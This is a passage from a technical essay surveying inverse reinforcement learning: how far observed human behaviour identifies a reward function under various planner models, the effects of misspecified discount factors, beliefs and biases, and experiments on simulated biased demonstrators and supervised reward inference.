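A person who always chooses optimally reveals which actions are best, but not by how much. If the snoozer stays in bed every morning, bed is worth more to her than an early start, but the difference could be slight or vast. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows that a reward function fits optimal behaviour exactly when each state can be given a value that equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state for every best action, and exceeds that sum for every other action. The value can exceed the sum by any amount, so optimal behaviour never determines the full ranking of policies. It determines the best policies only if the person uses all of her best actions. Someone who has two equally good routes to work but always takes the same one hides the tie. If the observer allows for hidden ties,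 a reward of zero everywhere fits whatever she does.

Boltzmann rationality reveals more, because the frequency of each mistake depends on its cost. Suppose the snoozer stays in bed on 73% of mornings. Then

$$\beta\,(Q_{\text{snooze}} - Q_{\text{up}}) = \ln\frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 1$$

Her behaviour determines this product but neither of its factors. A $\beta$ of 1 with a gap of 1 fits, and so does a $\beta$ of 2 with a gap of 0.5. On both readings she prefers to stay in bed, and only the scale differs. A machine doesn't need the scale to weigh her wishes against each other, but it does need it to weigh her sleep against that of a flatmate whom the alarm also wakes. A $\beta$ of −1 with a gap of −1 fits equally well, and on that reading she wants to get up and tends to choose the worse option. The assumption that people do better than chance, the first of the seven candidates, requires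 $\beta$ to be positive, so in this example it determines the sign of both factors but not their scale.

The third common planner is causal entropy maximisation. It describes a person who values variety in her own choices as well as reward, and who picks the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\, H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big]$$

The entropy $H$ is zero when she always takes the same action in a state and highest when she is equally likely to take any action. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much reward she would give up for variety. "Causal" means the entropy of each choice depends only on what has happened so far. The resulting policy has the same exponential form as Boltzmann rationality, but the value of reaching a state is $\alpha \ln \sum_a \exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$ instead of the value of the best action there.

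The two planners can therefore disagree about which action is best. Suppose one room has a single option worth 1 and another has ten options worth 0 each. An entropy maximiser with $\alpha$ at 1 and no discounting values the second room at $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ and enters it 79% of the time. A Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta$ at 1 would enter it 27% of the time.

Wanting variety for its own sake seems odd, and Rawat and Rust see no clear reason for it. But the economists' private shocks lead to the same behaviour, since a person with ten options may well find one that suits her on the day. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models are equivalent if the shocks are independent Gumbel draws with mean zero and unit scale, and $\alpha$ is 1. The same reward and discount factor then produce the same policy and the same distribution of data, so nobody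 could tell from any record of behaviour whether a person likes variety or has unrecorded reasons for her choices.

### Rewards that behaviour cannot separate

Even an observer who knows the planner exactly, including $\beta$ or $\alpha$, cannot rule out some changes to the reward. The best known is potential-based shaping. Give each state $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and define

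$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here the reward may also depend on the next state, $s'$. Each step adds the discounted potential of the state the person enters to her reward and subtracts the potential of the state she leaves. Over a whole life these terms cancel, except for a fixed amount that depends on where she started, so they cannot influence any choice.

For example, the snoozer's neighbour, who usually gets up, can be modelled with two states, bed and kitchen. The discount factor is 0.9, and the potential is 0 in bed and 10 in the kitchen.

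| What she does | Reward if she likes being up | Reward if she likes getting up |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in bed | 0 | 0 |
| Gets up | 0 | 9 |
| Stays in the kitchen | 1 | 0 |
| Goes back to bed | 1 | −9 |

On one account, she enjoys every period that she starts in the kitchen. On the other, she gets a burst of satisfaction from getting up and incurs a penalty for going back. If she is Boltzmann-rational, getting up is worth 0.9 more than staying in bed on both accounts, and staying in the kitchen is worth 0.9 more than going back. Her behaviour is therefore the same on both accounts, whatever the value of $\beta$.

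Behaviour also doesn't determine how an action's reward depends on its outcome. If getting up always succeeds, nobody can tell whether the 9 is for the attempt or for arriving in the kitchen. More generally, raising the reward for one outcome of an action and lowering it for another doesn't affect behaviour, as long as the average stays the same. Outcomes that never happen can have any reward. Skalse and Abate call this $S'$-redistribution.

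According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), when the observer knows the planner, and it follows Boltzmann rationality or causal entropy maximisation, the only ambiguities left in the reward are shaping and redistribution. Neither changes the ranking of policies, so unlimited data would show how the person ranks every policy in the observed environment.

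That guarantee ends when the environment changes. Suppose the bedroom door jams. If the neighbour likes being up, pulling at the door achieves nothing. If she likes getting up and the 9 units reward the attempt, each pull earns 9 units, so a machine serving her should keep her pulling at the door all day. Skalse and Abate show that none of the three planners can guarantee the right best policies under new dynamics or a new discount factor, even when the planner is correct. Guarantees do carry over to a new starting point, such as waking up in a different room.

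The remaining family can also contain a reward that merely restates the behaviour. Rawat and Rust point out that, under their version of the exponential model, setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it always fits her behaviour perfectly and makes her appear optimal. Under this reward, as under Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy decomposition, she wants to do what she does. It differs from her true reward only by shaping, so it is adequate as long as nothing in her world changes.

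### Which wrong planners each model tolerates

Real people do not match any of the three planners exactly, so Skalse and Abate ask what happens when an observer assumes one planner and the person uses another. They call a model robust to a particular mistake if every reward the observer could infer still meets the chosen standard. They assume that the observer knows the environment and the discount factor and may consider any reward function.

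| Assumed planner | Mistakes that preserve the ranking of all policies | Mistakes that preserve the best policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | A wrong positive $\beta$, and nothing else | Any planner that gives every action some chance and the best actions the highest chance |
| Causal entropy maximisation | A wrong positive $\alpha$, and nothing else | Some others, with no simple description |

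An observer who assumes optimality has no margin for error about the planner, because he treats the actions a person uses as the complete list of her best actions. If any other planner produced her behaviour, that list may be wrong. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can use the wrong $\beta$, because the error only rescales the rewards. The theorem lets $\beta$ depend on the reward function but not on the state. It therefore doesn't cover a snoozer who chooses carelessly at six and carefully at noon, and the observer may misjudge how she would trade the morning against the afternoon.

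The assumption of Boltzmann rationality can be wrong in far more ways when the observer only has to identify the best policies. The observer will identify them if, in every state, the person's most frequent action is a best one, even if $\beta$ changes by the hour or her errors do not follow an exponential curve. This condition is also necessary, which makes it an attractive candidate for a minimal assumption. But it implies that the best policy is to do every time what the person already does most of the time, so a machine could only remove her occasional lapses. It would tell a woman who snoozes on 73% of mornings to snooze on all of them, which is wrong if she wants to be up but gives in.

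### Small errors in the discount factor

The table assumes that the observer knows how steeply the person discounts the future. Choices alone may not reveal this. Suppose someone takes 100 today over 110 tomorrow, and reward is proportional to money. If a given sum brings her the same reward whichever day she receives it, then $100 > 110\gamma$, so her daily discount factor $\gamma$ is below about 0.909. If she doesn't discount at all, she must get an extra reward of more than 10 from having the money today. More generally, her choice fits any discount factor $\gamma$ and extra reward $b$ for which $100 + b > 110\gamma$.

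A daily factor of 0.909 is hard to believe, because it would reduce the value of money a month away to less than 6% of its present value. People who switch to the smaller sum once it is available immediately, as in Shah and colleagues' example, are evidence against any constant factor. An extra reward for immediate money would explain the switch, but so would a lapse of self-control. We can tell whether the extra 10 is something the person wants or a mistake only by making an assumption about people.

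In 2023, Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong discount factor can make an observer wrong about which policies are best, whichever of the three planners the observer assumes. They presumed that a nearly correct factor would lead to nearly correct conclusions, but their 2024 paper shows that this is not guaranteed. It measures the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies alike, to 1, when they rank them in reverse. For any two different discount factors, however close, the inferred reward can be at least 0.5 from the true reward. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to a 60-degree angle between the standardised rewards, treated as vectors.

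This theorem has three conditions. The planner must be insensitive to shaping, as all three planners are. The person's actions must affect what happens next in at least one state. The observer must allow every possible reward function.

The neighbour's case shows how such a large error can arise. Suppose she likes being up and has a discount factor of 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.91. One reward function that fits her behaviour perfectly under 0.91 assigns −910 to getting up, about 91 to each further period in the kitchen, and about 1,001 to going back to bed. At 0.91, these large values almost cancel, leaving a mild preference for being up. At 0.9, getting up and staying up is worth about −91, while staying in bed is worth 0. A machine that used this reward function with her true discount factor would therefore keep her in bed.

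If the machine had also planned with 0.91, the two errors would have cancelled and it would have told her to get up, at least in this house. The danger comes from using the reward in a system that discounts differently. A sensible algorithm might also avoid such a bizarre reward and choose one that assigns about 0.99 to each period in the kitchen, which is nearly right. The theorem establishes only that her behaviour gives the algorithm no reason to do so. Skalse and Abate add that economists' estimates of how steeply people discount cover a fairly wide range, so an observer can't just look the number up.

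### Small errors in beliefs

The same paper proves a matching result for the dynamics, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. The standard models use these probabilities to describe both the world and what the person believes about it, so an observer can get them wrong by misjudging either. The theorem applies to any planner that is insensitive to redistribution and again allows every reward function. As before, the error can be 0.5 or more, however small the mistake about the dynamics.

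Suppose that getting out of bed succeeds 99% of the time, but the observer thinks it succeeds 98% of the time. A reward of −100 for succeeding and 4,900 for failing averages zero at 98%, so the observer can add it to any other reward without changing how well that reward fits the behavior. At the true rate, it averages −50 per attempt. Multiplying both numbers by a thousand would make this loss a thousand times larger.

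Small errors about the policy itself can be just as serious. According to Skalse and Abate, any planner that responds continuously to rewards can produce almost identical behaviour from rewards that are almost as far apart as possible. Their proof requires the observer to allow all rewards of some fixed overall size. Someone who snoozes on 50.1% of mornings and someone who snoozes on 49.9% have opposite preferences under Boltzmann rationality, and it would take a very long record to tell them apart. How much this matters depends on $\beta$. Here $\beta$ times the gap is only 0.004. If $\beta$ is 1, the person barely cares, and a machine that gets her preference backwards does her little harm. If $\beta$ is 0.001, she cares a thousand times as much but is very bad at acting on it. Skalse and Abate's distance ignores the size of rewards, so it treats these two cases alike. (Hong and colleagues,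 who had studied small model errors in 2022, used a different distance.)

All these results describe the worst case, which relies on strange rewards, so an observer who could exclude those rewards might avoid it. For instance, a person who gets reward from only one kind of step has the same best policies at any discount factor, so an error about the factor does no harm. Skalse and Abate also sketch a probabilistic version. If the true reward has a 95% chance of belonging to some set of likely rewards, the algorithm picks from that set whenever it can, and the assumed planner is robust within it, then the inferred reward meets the standard with a probability of at least 95%. This is the best theoretical argument for the candidate assumption that people share some basic values. The assumption would only have to exclude the rewards that make small errors dangerous, not single out one reward.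 But the set must contain the person's true reward, and no theorem can supply such a set.

### How economists choose among the remaining rewards

Econometricians found the same ambiguity in dynamic discrete choice, the study of repeated choices with lasting consequences. The survey by Rawat and Rust credits Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002), among others, with showing that behaviour does not determine its causes. With two states and two actions, for example, a policy consists of two numbers, but Rawat and Rust count eleven in the rewards, beliefs and discount factor behind it. Magnac and Thesmar showed, in a result Kang restates for IRL, that two rewards lead to the same choices under given beliefs and a given discount factor exactly when they differ by shaping, with the next state's potential averaged over possible outcomes.

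Besides assuming accurate beliefs ("rational expectations") and a known discount factor, economists may assume that the reward follows a formula with only a few unknown numbers. Another common assumption is that the researcher already knows the reward of one action in each state, called an anchor action. Kang's proof that this is enough to recover the reward has three steps.

1. The ratio of two choice probabilities gives the difference between the values of the two actions, so every action's value follows from the anchor's.
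2. Since the anchor's reward is known, say zero, its value comes entirely from the future. This gives one equation for each state, and the equations have a single solution.
3. Subtracting the discounted future from each action's value leaves its reward.

Kang's example is a model of when to replace bus engines. The anchor is replacement, and the model takes the cost of a new engine as given. Nothing in a person's morning has a known price like this. One plausible anchor is to treat staying put as worth zero, both in bed and in the kitchen. For the neighbour, this anchor implies that she likes getting up. If she actually likes being up rather than getting up, the anchored model still fits her observed behaviour perfectly, but it mispredicts what she does when the door jams.

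Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both descriptions are accurate, because an anchor doesn't limit the behaviour the model can fit but does affect predictions about new environments, where it can be false.

Machine-learning researchers have tried to avoid anchors with adversarial IRL, which trains a classifier to distinguish the person's steps from a computer's imitation. The classifier's score is built from a reward and a potential in the hope of separating them. Kang shows that even fully successful training yields only the logarithm of the person's choice probabilities, which economists could already calculate. The reward separates from the potential only if it depends on the state alone, actions have deterministic outcomes, the possible moves connect the states well enough, and training reaches its exact optimum.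 Assuming that the neighbour's reward depends on the state alone leads to the conclusion that she likes being up. Two reasonable conventions therefore give opposite answers about her, though both fit all her past behaviour.

To estimate the discount factor, economists can use an exclusion restriction, which is an assumption that something affects a person's future but not her reward today. Suppose the snoozer has an important meeting at nine on some mornings. If the meeting changes the consequences of oversleeping but not how pleasant the bed is, economists can infer how much weight she gives to the future from how much more often she gets up on those mornings. Rawat and Rust cite Abbring and Daljord (2020) for a proof that, given rational expectations, certain restrictions on rewards identify the discount factor. The restriction is still a claim about her mind, and it could be false if she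 dreads the meeting and the bed feels better on those mornings as a result.

Where the reward is known, the method can recover beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues. The study assumes that a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and that beliefs follow a formula with few unknowns. The choice of serve then reveals how likely the server thinks each serve is to win. This uses the third candidate assumption, but few tasks have as clear a goal as tennis.

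Some questions can be answered without a convention. Suppose a gym pays the neighbour a known bonus each time she gets up, measured on the same scale as her other rewards. Both accounts of her rewards predict the same change in her behaviour, because they still differ only by shaping. According to Rawat and Rust, economists have identified classes of predictions that hold for every reward consistent with the data. A machine that only has to answer such questions does not need to recover the whole reward.

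### Watching people in more than one environment

A second environment can replace some of these conventions. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics are enough to identify a causal-entropy maximiser's reward up to a constant, if the reward depends only on the state and the action. Amin and Singh had explored using several environments in 2016. In the neighbour's case, the jammed door provides the second environment. If she likes being up, she has no reason to prefer pulling at the door to lying still, so she should do each about half the time. If each attempt gives her a reward of 9, she should pull at it almost always.

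The test works only if her reward and her way of planning are the same in both situations, and if she knows that the door has jammed. Someone who pulls at it from habit would look like someone who enjoys pulling. The test therefore relies on the second candidate assumption, that people plan alike in similar tasks. The environments must be similar enough for her planning to carry over and different enough to reveal shaping.

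Watching several people can help in a similar way. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues that observing experts with different planning horizons identifies both rewards and discount factors.

### People who are still learning

So far the person has had a fixed policy, but people often find out what they like by trying things. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of a film viewer who tries several genres before discovering that she prefers thrillers. They consider two assumptions about such a learner, which lead to very different conclusions.

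If the learner is a "no-regret" learner, whose average regret shrinks to zero, the observer can learn which action is best by a crude method, guessing each day that the learner wants whatever she did the day before. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who acts on these guesses loses at most 1 unit more reward in total than the learner loses through her own mistakes, or 1 unit more per state when there are several states.

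The observer can learn nothing else in general. A viewer who watches thrillers from the first day and never tries anything else has no regret if she likes only thrillers, and none if she likes every genre equally. Any prediction must be badly wrong in one of these two cases, and more data doesn't reduce the error. Similarly, under optimality, behaviour does not show how much worse the other actions are.

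A learner who converges to Boltzmann behaviour reveals much more, because she keeps taking inferior actions at rates that reflect their value. The model assumes that she chooses according to her current estimate of the rewards and that her average error shrinks to zero. The observer treats each action's frequency so far as its Boltzmann probability, takes the logarithm and divides by $\beta$. For example, if a viewer ends up choosing thrillers 73% of the time and comedies 27%, with $\beta$ at 1 and rewards that add up to zero, the method gives about 0.5 for thrillers and −0.5 for comedies. Her early experiments distort the frequencies less as the record grows. If her total error grows with the square root of time, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so the observer's average error also shrinks to zero. The bound is weak when some action is very rare, because there is little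 evidence about its value.

These guarantees again depend on information that behaviour doesn't supply. The observer must know $\beta$ and the sum of the rewards. With several states, the method recovers the long-run value of each action, not its immediate reward, and the observer must know the sum of these values in every state. This known sum serves the same purpose as an economist's anchor. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also leave open whether the observer can match the learner's final policy as efficiently as they conjecture.

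Neither assumption fits someone who wants to get up but hits snooze every morning for years. Her average regret does not fall, and her behaviour settles on the wrong action. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also acknowledge that their model leaves out the bounded rationality of real people. In the model, anyone who becomes perfectly Boltzmann-rational must have estimated every reward perfectly.

### What a perfect fit cannot prove

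A theorem shows what follows if people plan in a certain way, but not whether they do. In a single environment with no restriction on rewards, checking how well a model fits can't test whether people are Boltzmann-rational. Skalse and Abate note that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is Boltzmann-rational for some reward. The model would therefore fit random behaviour as well as planned behaviour. An anchored economic model has the same problem, because it has exactly as many free rewards as the policy has free parameters.

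Testing a planner therefore requires independent evidence about the reward, such as a task with a known goal, or behaviour in a second environment. Such a test still depends on the assumption that the person accepts the goal, or that she wants the same things in both environments. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 comparison by Orsini and colleagues, which found detectable differences between data from people and data simulated with the standard models. Skalse and Abate conclude that all three models are false as exact descriptions of people, and they expect any successor to be false too, except perhaps in narrow domains. Their theorems do not establish how large people's errors are, whether the errors are systematic, or whether they are similar across people.

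## Tests on simulated people with known biases

Nobody can observe a person's true reward function, so researchers can't check an inferred one against it. They can instead simulate a person with a program whose reward function and bias they choose, then give the program's behaviour to an IRL algorithm and compare the reward it infers with the one they wrote. They also control the bias, which is impossible with real people, who have several at once.

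### Learning the bias along with the reward

In 2019, Shah and colleagues used this design to test whether a few weak assumptions could replace a specific theory of human error. They first assumed that people plan alike in similar tasks, the second of the seven candidates. This doesn't determine the sign of the reward, so they also assumed either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the observer knows the reward in some of the tasks.

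The simulated people moved around gridworlds, maps of 14 by 14 squares with walls and seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. They sometimes slipped sideways when they moved. One planned perfectly and five had a bias. The myopic one saw only nearby rewards. The overconfident one underestimated the risk of slipping and walked close to the penalties, while the underconfident one made long detours around them. The other two overvalued immediate rewards. The "naive" one set off for a large reward but stopped at a smaller one on the way and stayed there. The "sophisticated" one foresaw this temptation and took a longer, more dangerous route to avoid it. Each of the six also had a noisy version that chose its actions by the Boltzmann formula, which made twelve simulated people in total.

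Both algorithms represent the planner as a neural network that takes a map and its rewards and returns a policy. The network imitates value iteration, a standard method that finds the best policy by repeatedly updating the value of each square from the values of its neighbours. Because the network learns the details of the update from data, it can learn to make the same planning mistakes as the demonstrator.

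The algorithm for known rewards has two steps.

1. It trains the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, until the network's policies match the demonstrator's.
2. It freezes the network and turns to 1,000 new tasks, adjusting the rewards little by little until the network returns the policies that the demonstrator actually followed.

The algorithm for near-optimal demonstrators is not given any of the demonstrators' rewards. It first trains a network to copy a simulated perfect planner, then uses the network to estimate the rewards behind 8,000 observed policies, and finally adjusts the network and the reward estimates together. It therefore uses the assumption of near-optimality only as a starting point.

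Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward by giving it to a perfect planner and measuring the true reward the planner collected, as a percentage of the maximum possible. The table shows their average scores for the six demonstrators without noise, the six with noise, and all twelve.

| Method | Without noise | With noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan perfectly | 87 | 47 | 67 |
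| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network that learns the bias from known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network that starts near-optimal, then learns the bias | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| The same without the near-optimal start | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exact planner with no learned bias | 96 | 48 | 72 |

On average, learning the bias beat both of the usual fixed assumptions, perfect planning and Boltzmann rationality. The gain was largest for the two noisy demonstrators who overvalued immediate rewards. With known rewards, the algorithm scored about 99% on both, while assuming Boltzmann rationality gave 77% and 75%. For demonstrators without noise, learning the bias did no better than assuming perfect planning. This is partly because a planner can get a nearly optimal score on these maps by going to the best square and staying there, and even a biased demonstrator reveals that square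 by ending up on it.

The network itself lowered the score for the perfect demonstrator by about ten points, even though there was no bias to learn. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation, the score was 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the network that learned from known rewards and 88.5% for the one that started near-optimal. One likely reason is that the network made only ten rounds of updates, which may be too few for a distant reward to affect the values near the start. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias, and recommended a middle course between learning everything from data and building in known human biases.

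Their figures support that conclusion only for demonstrators without noise. The exact planner scored only 8.7% on the plain Boltzmann demonstrator, and across all twelve demonstrators it did 18 points worse than the network that learned from known rewards. A fairer comparison would use an exact planner that allowed for the right amount of noise.

The joint algorithm needed the near-optimal start. Without it, the algorithm recovered 2.6% of the available reward for every demonstrator, as if the inferred rewards had nothing to do with the behaviour. Yet this version made the best predictions when Shah and colleagues moved the walls, kept the rewards the same and used each method to predict the demonstrator's actions. It predicted 72.4% of the perfect demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version with the near-optimal start. The exact planner, which had recovered almost all the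 reward, predicted only 25.7%. (High accuracy is difficult because several actions are often equally good.) A standard training method had thus produced something close to one of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate decompositions.

### Going straight from behaviour to reward

If approximating the planner causes the loss, one remedy is to leave the planner out. *Supervised Reward Inference*, which appeared in 2025 and has since been revised, trains a network to map behaviour directly to rewards. Its training data cover many tasks, and for each task they contain some behaviour and a sample of states labelled with their true rewards. One part of the network condenses the behaviour into a list of numbers. Another part combines that list with any given state and predicts the reward there. Training shrinks the squared difference between the predicted and true rewards:

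$$\min_{f,\,g}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(g(s, f(\text{behaviour})) - R(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $f$ condenses the behaviour, $g$ predicts the reward, and $R(s)$ is the true reward in state $s$. Nothing in the formula describes how the demonstrator plans.

The paper reran Shah and colleagues' gridworld test 30 times, using 5,000 labelled policies for training and 2,000 to choose the best version of the network. The direct method scored close to the maximum for all twelve demonstrators and matched or beat the known-rewards algorithm on every one. The paper conjectures that the known-rewards algorithm suffers because it works in two stages, first approximating the planner and then inferring the rewards through that approximation.

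The method also works when the demonstrations don't attempt the task. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a target, but the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching towards the target without touching the object. A robot trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, on a scale where 0 means that the object gets no closer and 1 means that it is at the target throughout. Training on the true reward gave 0.90, and three standard imitation methods scored about zero. In another task, the arm only had to reach a target, but the demonstrations circled the target's mirror image. The method still scored 0.93, compared with 0.96 for the true reward. It therefore doesn't need to assume that people do better than chance, because it can use the labels to infer how their behaviour relates to the goal.

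The paper proves that, as the number of training tasks grows, the inferred reward approaches the average of all the rewards that could have produced the behaviour, weighted by their probability. Planning for this average gives the highest expected reward when that behaviour is the only evidence. The proof assumes that the network can represent the right answer, that training finds it, that the labelled states cover every state that matters, and that the behaviour seen in use comes from the same distribution as the behaviour in training.

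The theorem guarantees a choice that is good on average, but that choice may still be wrong for a particular person. Suppose the training data include 100 women with the same alarm log. For 60 of them, an early start is worth 2 units less than staying in bed, and for the other 40 it is worth 2 units more. The average difference is $0.6 \times (-2) + 0.4 \times 2 = -0.4$, so a machine that acts on this average leaves all 100 in bed, which is the wrong choice for 40 of them. More logs of the same kind would not help the machine tell the two groups apart.

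The example also shows how strict the "same distribution" condition is. Shah and colleagues' known-rewards algorithm requires people to plan the same way in training and in use. The direct method also requires them to want the same things in the same proportions. If the machine moved to a town where 60 of every 100 such snoozers wanted to be up, the correct average would be +0.4, but the machine would still use −0.4.

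### Where the labels would come from

Most of the robot experiments used 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. With 80 tasks and 100 labels each, the score for picking up an object after misleading demonstrations fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Where the labelled states left gaps, the network sometimes inferred rewards with false peaks, and robots trained on those rewards exploited the peaks. A simulator can supply as many labels as needed because its programmers wrote the rewards.

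There is no such source for human values. The paper mentions sparse annotations, stated preferences and facial expressions as possible substitutes, and calls learning from them an important open problem. But these are all behaviour too. Using a smile as a label requires a theory of when people smile, and the labels were supposed to make such theories unnecessary. *Human irrationality* raises the same problem with asking people to write down their own reward functions. If the experimenters were wrong about the biases that shaped those reports, they would still be wrong about what the subjects wanted, however well an algorithm reproduced the answers.

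Experimenters could instead assign the goal, for example by paying people to land a simulated spacecraft. The goal label is then correct as long as the participants accept the goal. But the method would have to carry over to what people want for themselves, and a woman who is paid to get up at six may plan differently than she would if she wanted to get up then anyway. Assignable goals also tend to have a clear score, which leaves out much of what people care about.

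A systematic mistake in the labels would be hard to notice. If the people who labelled the alarm logs thought that all snoozing was weakness, the network would learn to classify all snoozing as weakness, and tests on logs labelled by the same people would not reveal the mistake. The method would still rely on a normative assumption, but the assumption would be in the training data instead of the algorithm.

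### Biases that reveal more than perfect planning

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan found that some biases make people's rewards easier to infer. They simulated biased people by altering the equation for the value of an action, one part at a time. For instance, changing the discount factor makes a simulated person short-sighted, and changing the transition probabilities makes the person optimistic or gives them an illusion of control. In the main tests, the observer inferring the rewards knew the kind and strength of the bias.

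The simulated people acted in 20 random environments with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions, and their rewards were inferred using exact probability calculations. With 30 observed steps, every kind of bias except feeling losses and gains unevenly was, at some strength, more informative about the rewards than perfect planning. A certain degree of optimism was the most informative.

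A small gridworld shows how this can happen. A perfect planner walks around a hole in the ice to reach a reward of 4, whether a smaller reward elsewhere is worth 1 or nothing. A short-sighted planner heads for the smaller reward only if it is worth 1, so an observer can infer that reward's value from the short-sighted planner's route but not from the perfect planner's.

The same thing happened in a driving simulation, in which a car had to merge into traffic and the driver had one of four reward functions. The researchers measured the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer gives to the true reward. It starts at $\ln 4 \approx 1.386$ when the four rewards are equally likely.

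| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss after watching |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 |
| 5 | 0.824 |
| 7 | 1.383 |

The observer learned almost nothing from the most far-sighted driver, because that driver merged in much the same way under all four rewards. The most short-sighted driver went off the road to overtake if the reward for speed was high enough, and otherwise merged. Watching this driver gave the observer about as much information as narrowing four possibilities down to two.

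This advantage depends on the observer having the right model. An observer that assumed Boltzmann rationality often made worse inferences than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its initial probabilities. In the gridworld, a person who can plan only four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward without knowing about a better one further away. A Boltzmann observer assumes that she compared the two, and concludes that the near one can't be worth much less than the far one.

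Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans had warned of such errors in a 2017 essay, *Model misspecification and inverse reinforcement learning*. Shah and colleagues cite it for the claim that a wrong model of someone's failings can lead to arbitrarily bad results.

An approximately correct model of a person's bias may be good enough. In many of Chan, Critch and Dragan's tests, an observer who knew the kind of bias but misjudged its strength still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Confusing two forms of short-sightedness, a limited horizon and steep discounting, also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness. This is encouraging for shared assumptions, because assuming that people are short-sighted about a kind of choice is much weaker than assuming an exact discount factor. Someone must still know which kind of bias is present. Chan, Critch and Dragan also suggest training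 people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, so that the robot learns more.

### When small errors stay small

No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to only a slightly wrong reward. Under Skalse and Abate's theorems, the error in the reward can be large when the observer considers every possible reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) assumes instead that an observer with the right model could identify a single reward from the data. It measures the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

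Hong and colleagues proved that in tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel by any angle, an observer can be badly wrong about what a person wants even if his model of her is almost exactly right. For any model and any finite set of observed actions, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but wants something very different from what the observer infers. In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and people prefer either high or low numbers. One person prefers low numbers but hugely overestimates the value of a tiny range of actions around 1. An observer who sees her choose 1 wrongly concludes that she prefers high numbers, although the range is so narrow that her overall behaviour hardly differs from the model's prediction. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk has to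 coincide with the exact actions the observer saw.

Their encouraging result limits the average error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the set of numbers that define the true reward, and $\tilde\theta$ is the observer's estimate of them. The person's real policy is $\pi^*$, and $\tilde\pi$ is the policy the observer's model predicts for the true reward. The right-hand side averages the divergence between these policies over the states the person visits. The constant $c$ is larger when the behaviour fits wrong rewards much worse than the right one. Halving the average divergence between the model's policy and the real one halves the upper limit on the squared error in the reward estimate.

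The theorem requires both policies to be "strongly log-concave" in the reward. Roughly, if an action becomes less attractive as some reward rises, it must not become attractive again as the reward rises further. Hong and colleagues show that this condition can fail even in a simple grid of nine squares, where going up is best if the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

The limit can also be too loose to be useful. For a person who discounts the future more steeply than the observer thinks, they show that the divergence is at most

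$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\;|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $\tilde\gamma$ and $\gamma^*$ are the assumed and real discount factors. Their gridworlds have five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98. If the person's factor is really 0.97, the formula gives 500. The unknown reward in these gridworlds lies between 1 and 4, so its squared error can never exceed 9, and the theorem says nothing useful unless $c$ is above about 110.

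The reassurance therefore has to come from the experiments. In three gridworlds, the simulated person could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal worth 3, and 30% of moves went astray. Some simulated people underestimated that risk, and others discounted future rewards too steeply. As the bias grew, the estimated value of the goal moved gradually away from 3. The pattern was similar in Lunar Lander, including for simulated players who were still learning the game. In this video game, the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the observer has to infer where the pad is.

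Hong and colleagues then collected games from ten real people and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers mixed more of the imitated human play into an observer that initially assumed near-perfect play, its estimates of the pad's position improved steadily. This is the only test in this group to use human behaviour, and it supports the view that better models of people lead to better estimates of what they want. But the test estimated only one number, the players had accepted the game's goal in advance, and the researchers trained the improved model on human play towards a pad whose position they already knew.

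### Options the person never considered

An observer can correctly model how someone chooses and still be mistaken about which options she considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed a cheaper, larger bag. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

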